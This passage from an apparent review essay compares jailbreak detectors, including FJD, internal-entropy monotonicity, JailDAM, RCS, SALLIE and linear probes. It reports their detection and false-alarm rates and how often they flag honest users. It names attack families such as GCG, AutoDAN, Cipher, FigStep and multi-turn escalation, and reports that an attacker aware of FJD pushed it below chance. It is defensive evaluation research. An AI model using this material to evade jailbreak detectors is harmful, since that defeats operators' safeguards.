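The next table shows how FJD performed at a single threshold in each test. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, in per cent.

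| Attack | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Guanaco-7B | Guanaco-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.1 / 2.4 | 97.5 / 5.9 | 62.1 / 27.8 | 65.8 / 18.7 | 90.2 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 25.9 |
| AutoDAN | 93.3 / 12.9 | 95.8 / 9.7 | 67.7 / 22.6 | 95.4 / 12.1 | 81.7 / 19.2 | 86.8 / 44.1 |
| Cipher | 98.5 / 3.9 | 98.7 / 1.1 | 83.6 / 19.6 | 99.2 / 14.1 | 81.2 / 26.1 | 84.2 / 28.3 |

If 1% of prompts were jailbreaks, 47% of alarms would be correct in the best case here (Cipher on Llama2-13B) and 1.9% in the worst (AutoDAN on Guanaco-13B). Even these figures may overstate how well the method would work in practice. The false-alarm rate for a single model varies considerably with the attack, although the benign prompts come from the same sources, which suggests that the threshold was set separately for each attack. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose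 one threshold for all of them.

The benign prompts were also fairly easy. They came from a heavily filtered set of conversations with GPT-4, a collection of reasoning problems and a language-understanding benchmark. These sources provide little evidence about honest users who write clumsily or ask about sensitive subjects. Requests for stories or poems might also cause more false alarms than factual questions, because the answers could start with many different words, but the published rates don't separate the two.

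Chen and colleagues got better results by learning the instruction instead of writing it by hand. They adjusted its numerical representation so that the model became more certain after benign prompts and spread its probability evenly after GCG and AutoDAN jailbreaks. This resembles outlier exposure, with jailbreaks as the outliers, but it trains an instruction instead of a classifier. On Vicuna-7B, AUROC against AutoDAN rose from 79.6% to 99.7%. Against Cipher, which was not in the training examples, it rose from 86.3% to 93.1%.

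An attacker who knows about FJD and has full access to the model can defeat it. When the attacker accounted for the handwritten instruction in an attack on Vicuna-7B, FJD's AUROC fell to 47.6%, slightly below chance. It stayed near 90% when the attacker prepared the prompts on a different model. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret. They also acknowledge that its effect on confidence varies between models.

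### Uncertainty inside the model

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal in the model's internal layers while it reads the prompt. They used entropy, which takes the whole distribution over next tokens into account:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and log 10, or about 2.30, when ten tokens share it equally. To calculate entropy at a layer in the middle of the network, Nikolenko and colleagues applied the model's final output matrix to that layer's internal state. This technique, called the logit lens, roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

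They did this at each token of the prompt and measured how entropy changed from one token to the next. Their most successful measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. If entropy goes from 5 to 4, 4.5, 3 and then 2, it falls on three of the four steps, so monotonicity is 0.75 for Llama or Qwen.

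The study paired three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of benign ones (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak), for six combinations in all. The harmful prompts are requests for harmful material, and the study didn't check whether any of them got past a model's safety training. It therefore tests detection of harmful requests more than detection of successful jailbreaks. The table gives the AUROC of monotonicity, as a percentage, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

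| Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 97.1 | 93.9 | 74.1 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 95.6 | 92.8 | 72.5 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 79.0 | 79.7 | 70.4 |
| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 99.9 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 99.6 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 93.6 | 98.1 | 80.1 |
| Average of the six pairings | | 94.1 | 94.1 | 75.9 |
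| JailbreakBench (average) | All three sets | 34.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 |

The last row uses the same harmful prompts but takes its benign ones from JailbreakBench, where they were written to resemble harmful requests in style and subject. AUROC fell from 94.1% to below 35% on Llama and Qwen. At that level, the detector rated a random benign prompt as more suspicious than a random harmful one about two times in three.

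Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that monotonicity reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Some of the high scores could come from simple differences between the collections, such as length. On Llama, monotonicity's average AUROC was already 93.1% at the fifth of the model's 32 layers, almost as high as at the layer in the table. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave comparing monotonicity with simple measures of length and topic to future work.

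The paper describes the drop as a diagnostic finding, not as a rise in false alarms under typical conditions, because most users make routine requests. This is reasonable for the overall rate, but the false alarms would fall on people with legitimate questions about sensitive matters. JailbreakBench's benign prompts include questions about disposing of hazardous medical waste and approaching the immigration authorities after overstaying a visa.

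The AUROC sets a minimum for how many of these people the detector would flag. If the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate a, it catches at least 95% at every higher rate, so the AUROC is at least 0.95(1 − a). The average AUROC on Llama is 34.8%, so a threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts would flag an average of at least 63% of the JailbreakBench questions.

Some of these flags may be less clearly wrong than the labels imply. One prompt that JailbreakBench counts as benign is a request for an email that gets a user to give their login details, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the email is for a real company or a fraudster.

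## JailDAM and its successor: telling a new topic from a harmful one

The false alarms on JailbreakBench were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A detector that learns only from benign queries can also flag a harmless prompt just because its topic is new. The best measurements of this error come from jailbreak detectors for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Here, a malicious query is one that tries to get harmful output from such a model.

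### How JailDAM scores a query

In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a detector that needs neither examples of jailbreaks nor access to the model's internals. They focused on attacks that hide a harmful request in an image. FigStep, for example, writes the harmful instructions into a picture and sends it with an innocent-looking text prompt.

JailDAM works in four steps:

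1. GPT-4o, a large language model, turns a content policy into lists of short concepts, about 40 for each forbidden category. The privacy list includes "data breaches" and "tracking pixels".
2. CLIP, a network that produces comparable embeddings for images and text, encodes these concepts. The stored embeddings form JailDAM's memory.
3. CLIP also encodes the text and image of each new query. JailDAM compares both with every stored concept and applies the softmax, Z = softmax(E(x)·Pᵀ/√d), where E(x) is the query's embedding, P holds the concept embeddings and d is the length of an embedding.
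4. An autoencoder, trained only on benign queries, tries to reconstruct Z. The squared error is the suspicion score.

JailDAM describes each query by its similarities to the harmful concepts in its memory, but the softmax discards the overall level of those similarities and keeps only their pattern across concepts. The score is the autoencoder's error, which reflects how much that pattern differs from those of the benign training queries, not how close the query is to the harmful concepts. JailDAM is therefore a one-class detector, and a chest X-ray could have an unusual pattern simply because the training data contained no X-rays.

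The memory also changes during use. When the largest softmax value passes a threshold, JailDAM replaces its least-used concept with the part of the new query's embedding that the closest stored concepts don't explain, without anyone checking whether the query was malicious. This adaptation raised AUROC by 2 to 11 points, depending on the collection of attacks, but 528 of the 746 test samples were jailbreaks. On a public service, honest users would send most of the queries that could enter the memory of "unsafe" concepts.

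Nian and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 95.5%, about ten points above the next-best detector. All 218 benign test samples came from MM-Vet, a collection of general questions about images. The full defence sends each flagged query to the model with an instruction to refuse it, so an honest user whose query is wrongly flagged doesn't get an answer.

### The re-test with unfamiliar benign queries

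Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, first showed how easy this kind of test is. They fitted two elementary one-class detectors to 414 benign samples from a newer version of MM-Vet and tested them on the rest of that collection and the same three sources of attacks. One detector measured the distance from a query to its nearest benign neighbours, and the other measured its Mahalanobis distance from the benign data:

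D(z, μ, Σ) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the query's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the benign queries' representations. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where benign queries vary a lot. The representations were hidden states from the vision-language model LLaVA, which are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer.

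The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 96.38% and the Mahalanobis detector 99.36%. Neither was trained on any attacks. In a plot of the hidden states, the MM-Vet queries and the attacks form separate clusters, so a simple measure of distance from MM-Vet is enough to tell them apart.

The harder test expanded JailDAM's test set with benign queries from VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about medical images, and Alpaca, a collection of text-only instructions. The malicious queries came from MM-SafetyBench, one of the original attack collections.

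| | MM-Vet as the only benign data | VQA-RAD and Alpaca added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9126 | 0.7057 |
| Precision | 0.9491 | 0.5692 |
| Detection rate (recall) | 0.9762 | 0.9452 |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it flagged many more harmless queries. The average reconstruction error was 0.0990 for the familiar benign queries, 0.1576 for the malicious ones and 0.1660 for the medical questions, so the average medical question looked slightly more suspicious than the average attack. Errors on the text-only instructions were lower.

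An operator might want some of these medical flags. The JailDAM paper lists health consultation among its harmful categories, along with legal opinions and financial advice. But the score rises with unfamiliarity, so it would also rise for a new subject that the operator permits.

The fall in precision also overstates the effect of the new subjects, because precision depends on the ratio of malicious to benign queries. The original test had an area under the precision-recall curve of 98.04% and an AUROC of 91.26%, which is possible only if malicious queries outnumbered benign ones by at least 3.6 to one. The precision and recall in the table then imply a false-alarm rate of about 19% or more on the familiar MM-Vet queries. If half the queries had been benign, precision would have been 84% or less even without new subjects. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio, so its fall of nearly 21 points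 is better evidence that the new benign queries were harder to separate from attacks.

### Comparing two distances

Hua and colleagues conclude that one-class detectors fail to distinguish malicious intent from a mere change in distribution. Their solution, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), measures a query's distance from known malicious examples as well as from benign ones. The distances below are invented to illustrate the difference.

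| Query | Distance to benign examples | Distance to malicious examples | Benign distance minus malicious distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a holiday photo | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Question about an X-ray | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Jailbreak | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A one-class detector uses only the first distance and rates the X-ray question as the most suspicious. Using the difference between the two distances ranks the jailbreak first. But the X-ray question scores below zero only because it is far from the malicious examples. If that distance were 5 instead of 9, its score would be 2, and a threshold of zero would flag it.

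RCS uses the vision-language model's own hidden states at the last token of the prompt. To choose a layer, Hua and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts, each pairing a harmless prompt with a harmful one that was nearly identical in wording and subject. They looked for layers where the harmless and harmful prompts were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The middle layers separated the two groups best, around layers 14 to 16 of the 32 in LLaVA.

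A hidden state there has 4,096 numbers, too many for reliable distance estimates from about 2,000 training samples. A small network g reduces it to 256 numbers. Its training loss has two parts:

L_dataset = Σ_same ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ + Σ_different max(0, m_d − ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖)

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖)

The first part pulls together samples from the same dataset and pushes samples from different datasets at least m_d apart. The second pushes the centres of the benign and malicious samples at least m_s apart and has five times the weight of the first.

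Hua and colleagues tested two scores on the reduced representation z. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a normal distribution to each training dataset and takes the nearest one of each kind:

s_MCD(x) = min over benign datasets of D(z, μ, Σ) − min over malicious datasets of D(z, μ, Σ)

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) scales z to length 1 and uses the distances to its 50th-nearest benign and 50th-nearest malicious examples:

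s_KCD(x) = ‖z − z₅₀(benign)‖ − ‖z − z₅₀(malicious)‖

A high score means that the query lies closer to the malicious examples. Both scores are meant to approximate the likelihood ratio, the best score for separating two known groups. Under a normal distribution, log p(z) equals −½D² − ½ log|Σ| plus a constant. If D_b and D_m are the distances to the benign and malicious distributions, the log-likelihood ratio is therefore

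½(D_b² − D_m²) + ½ log(|Σ_b| / |Σ_m|)

MCD drops the second term and uses the distances without squaring them. As a result, it can rank queries differently from the true log-likelihood ratio, although Hua and colleagues describe the two as monotonically related. With equal covariances, a query at distances of 3 and 1 has an MCD score of 2 and a log ratio of 4, while a query at distances of 11 and 10 has an MCD score of 1 and a log ratio of 10.5. This departure from the theory may help honest users, because MCD gives only a modest score to a query that is far from everything the defender has seen.

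### Better ranking and fewer false alarms are separate gains

The main test used roughly equal numbers of benign and malicious queries, from sources that were mostly absent from training. The benign sources included VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs) and XSTest (harmless prompts that contain alarming words). The malicious sources included FigStep, an attack type the detectors had not seen in training. This test did not include the medical questions from the earlier one.

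Hua and colleagues also built a contrastive version of JailDAM. It adds a second autoencoder, trained on malicious queries, and subtracts its error from that of the autoencoder trained on benign queries. The results are percentages, and each new detector is shown at its best layer. The last column assumes that 1% of queries are malicious.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
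|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 78.9 | 70.6 | 27.1 | 2.6 |
| JailDAM, contrastive version | 91.5 | 93.4 | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| KCD on LLaVA | 97.7 | 94.1 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| MCD on LLaVA | 98.6 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| KCD on Qwen2.5-VL | 96.3 | 96.1 | 17.8 | 5.2 |
| MCD on Qwen2.5-VL | 98.1 | 98.2 | 24.2 | 3.9 |

Adding malicious data to JailDAM improved its ranking, raising AUROC by 12.6 points, but the false-alarm rate fell by only 2.7 points. At the chosen thresholds, nearly all the benefit was in catching more attacks.

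The way Hua and colleagues chose thresholds helps explain this. They maximized a combination of balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign queries accepted) and F1 on held-out training data. In balanced accuracy, a one-point gain in detection offsets a one-point rise in false alarms, but when benign queries are 99 times as common, that trade adds 99 false alarms for each extra malicious query caught.

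KCD and MCD reduced false alarms substantially on LLaVA, but most of their alarms would still be false. MCD has the highest AUROC in the table, yet KCD raises fewer false alarms at its threshold. The rates also depend on the random starting point of training. Across 20 runs that differed only in that starting point, KCD's false-alarm rate on LLaVA averaged 10.1% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and the best run reached 1.7%.

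### Would a stricter threshold be enough?

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that most real requests are benign. They argue that an operator can use validation data to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below, say, 1%, and that their high AUROC indicates a high detection rate even at that threshold. They don't report a detection rate at such a threshold.

AUROC alone can't establish this. A detector could match MCD's AUROC of 98.6% by catching nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 1.4% and everything after that. Real scores are unlikely to follow this pattern. If the benign and malicious scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 98.6% would mean a detection rate of about 78% at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1% of queries were malicious, about 44% of alarms would then be correct. That would be a large improvement, but the figure depends on the assumed distributions.

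Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, provide measurements under a strict threshold. Their own detector, SALLIE, also compares a query's hidden states with benign and malicious examples. At each of several layers, it finds the query's k nearest neighbours among roughly 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious training examples and calculates the malicious share:

p(x) = (number of malicious neighbours) / k

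It then averages these shares across the layers. The score doesn't use the distances to the neighbours, so a query isn't suspicious just because it is far from all the examples. Azov and colleagues count both jailbreaks and prompt injections as malicious. A prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in a document or web page, meant to override the instructions of the application using the model.

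They chose thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 0.1% on more than 15,000 benign validation samples, then tested those thresholds on separate data. They did the same for KCD, using the same data and three small vision-language models.

| Detector and model | False alarms: text | Text jailbreaks caught | False alarms: images | Image jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 61% | 11% | 100% |
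| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 6% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 32% | 83% | 9% | 99% |
| KCD, Gemma-3 | 4% | 69% | 34% | 100% |
| KCD, SmolVLM2 | 7% | 4% | 1% | 29% |

On new data, KCD on Phi-3.5 flagged 32% of benign text, more than 300 times the false-alarm limit set in validation. SALLIE's false-alarm rate on images with the same model was more than 100 times the limit. An operator who sets a threshold for 1% false alarms can therefore count on that rate only for benign queries like those in the validation data.

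Azov and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because SALLIE is their own detector, and KCD's results varied with the random start of its training. They also didn't test LLaVA, the model on which KCD had done best. But SALLIE had the same problem. On Gemma-3, most of its false alarms on text came from benign items in two sources, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Dolly (general instructions).

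SALLIE did much better in some settings. With Phi-3.5 on text, if 1% of queries were malicious and all of those were jailbreaks of the kind tested, about 55% of alarms would be correct. For images, Azov and colleagues tried a configuration chosen to work across models and adjusted only its threshold for Phi-3.5. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 of 0.99, better than the version they had tuned fully to that model. Fitting a detector more closely to the validation data can therefore raise its false-alarm rate on other data. However, the whole test had only about 1,000 benign samples, so a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% could easily have raised no false alarms.

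The comparison also included general-purpose language models that classified each query as malicious or not. GPT-4.1 mini flagged no benign text and 0.2% of benign images, and caught 93% of text jailbreaks and 67% of image jailbreaks. Generating a verdict for every query adds delay and cost. Most of the benign image queries came from standard collections of questions about pictures, so these false alarm rates may not apply to people who ask about sensitive subjects.

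### What a detector learns from malicious examples

Contrastive scoring protects honest users only if the detector has learned what makes the malicious examples harmful. If it has instead learned how those examples are worded, it could flag a harmless question with similar wording and miss a harmful one with different wording.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states. They trained a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, on the final-layer hidden state of each prompt's last token. Accuracy was at least 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

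They then trained probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on collections not used in training, with ordinary instructions from Dolly and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four of the 14 combinations of model and training data.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar collections | Dolly: false alarms | HarmBench: detected | AdvBench: detected |
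|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

No probe detected more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in either unseen collection. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's ordinary instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. A badly placed threshold can't explain those cases, because a score that ranked harmful requests above ordinary ones would flag a larger share of the harmful requests at any threshold.

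Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to surface patterns. They first showed that a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, nearly matched the probes on familiar collections, with an accuracy of 84% to 100%.

Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and data. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to break the original pattern, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the phrasing.

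Individual words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

These probes were simpler than RCS, and each learned from only one harmful collection. Hua and colleagues trained RCS on six collections, used near-identical pairs of prompts to choose layers, and caught most attacks from sources outside the training set. The probes' results therefore don't predict RCS's error rates. But part of RCS's training loss rewards the network for recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, which could encourage it to rely on a collection's characteristic phrasing.

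RCS also failed on a new kind of attack when Hua and colleagues tested it on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. With no such conversations in its training data, its accuracy was 11.2%, because these conversations look much like benign queries. Adding five to ten examples improved accuracy dramatically, so a defender who has identified a new attack can update RCS with little data.

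Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, separate what a user wants (the goal) from how the user presents the request (the framing), a different approach that could also help with unfamiliar topics. They train a small network to split a language model's hidden state into a representation of each, using pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. Their detector, FrameShield, checks only the framing for anomalies. In principle, a plainly worded medical question should then look normal even if the subject is new, but a harmless question that a novelist sets inside an elaborate scene could still look suspicious.
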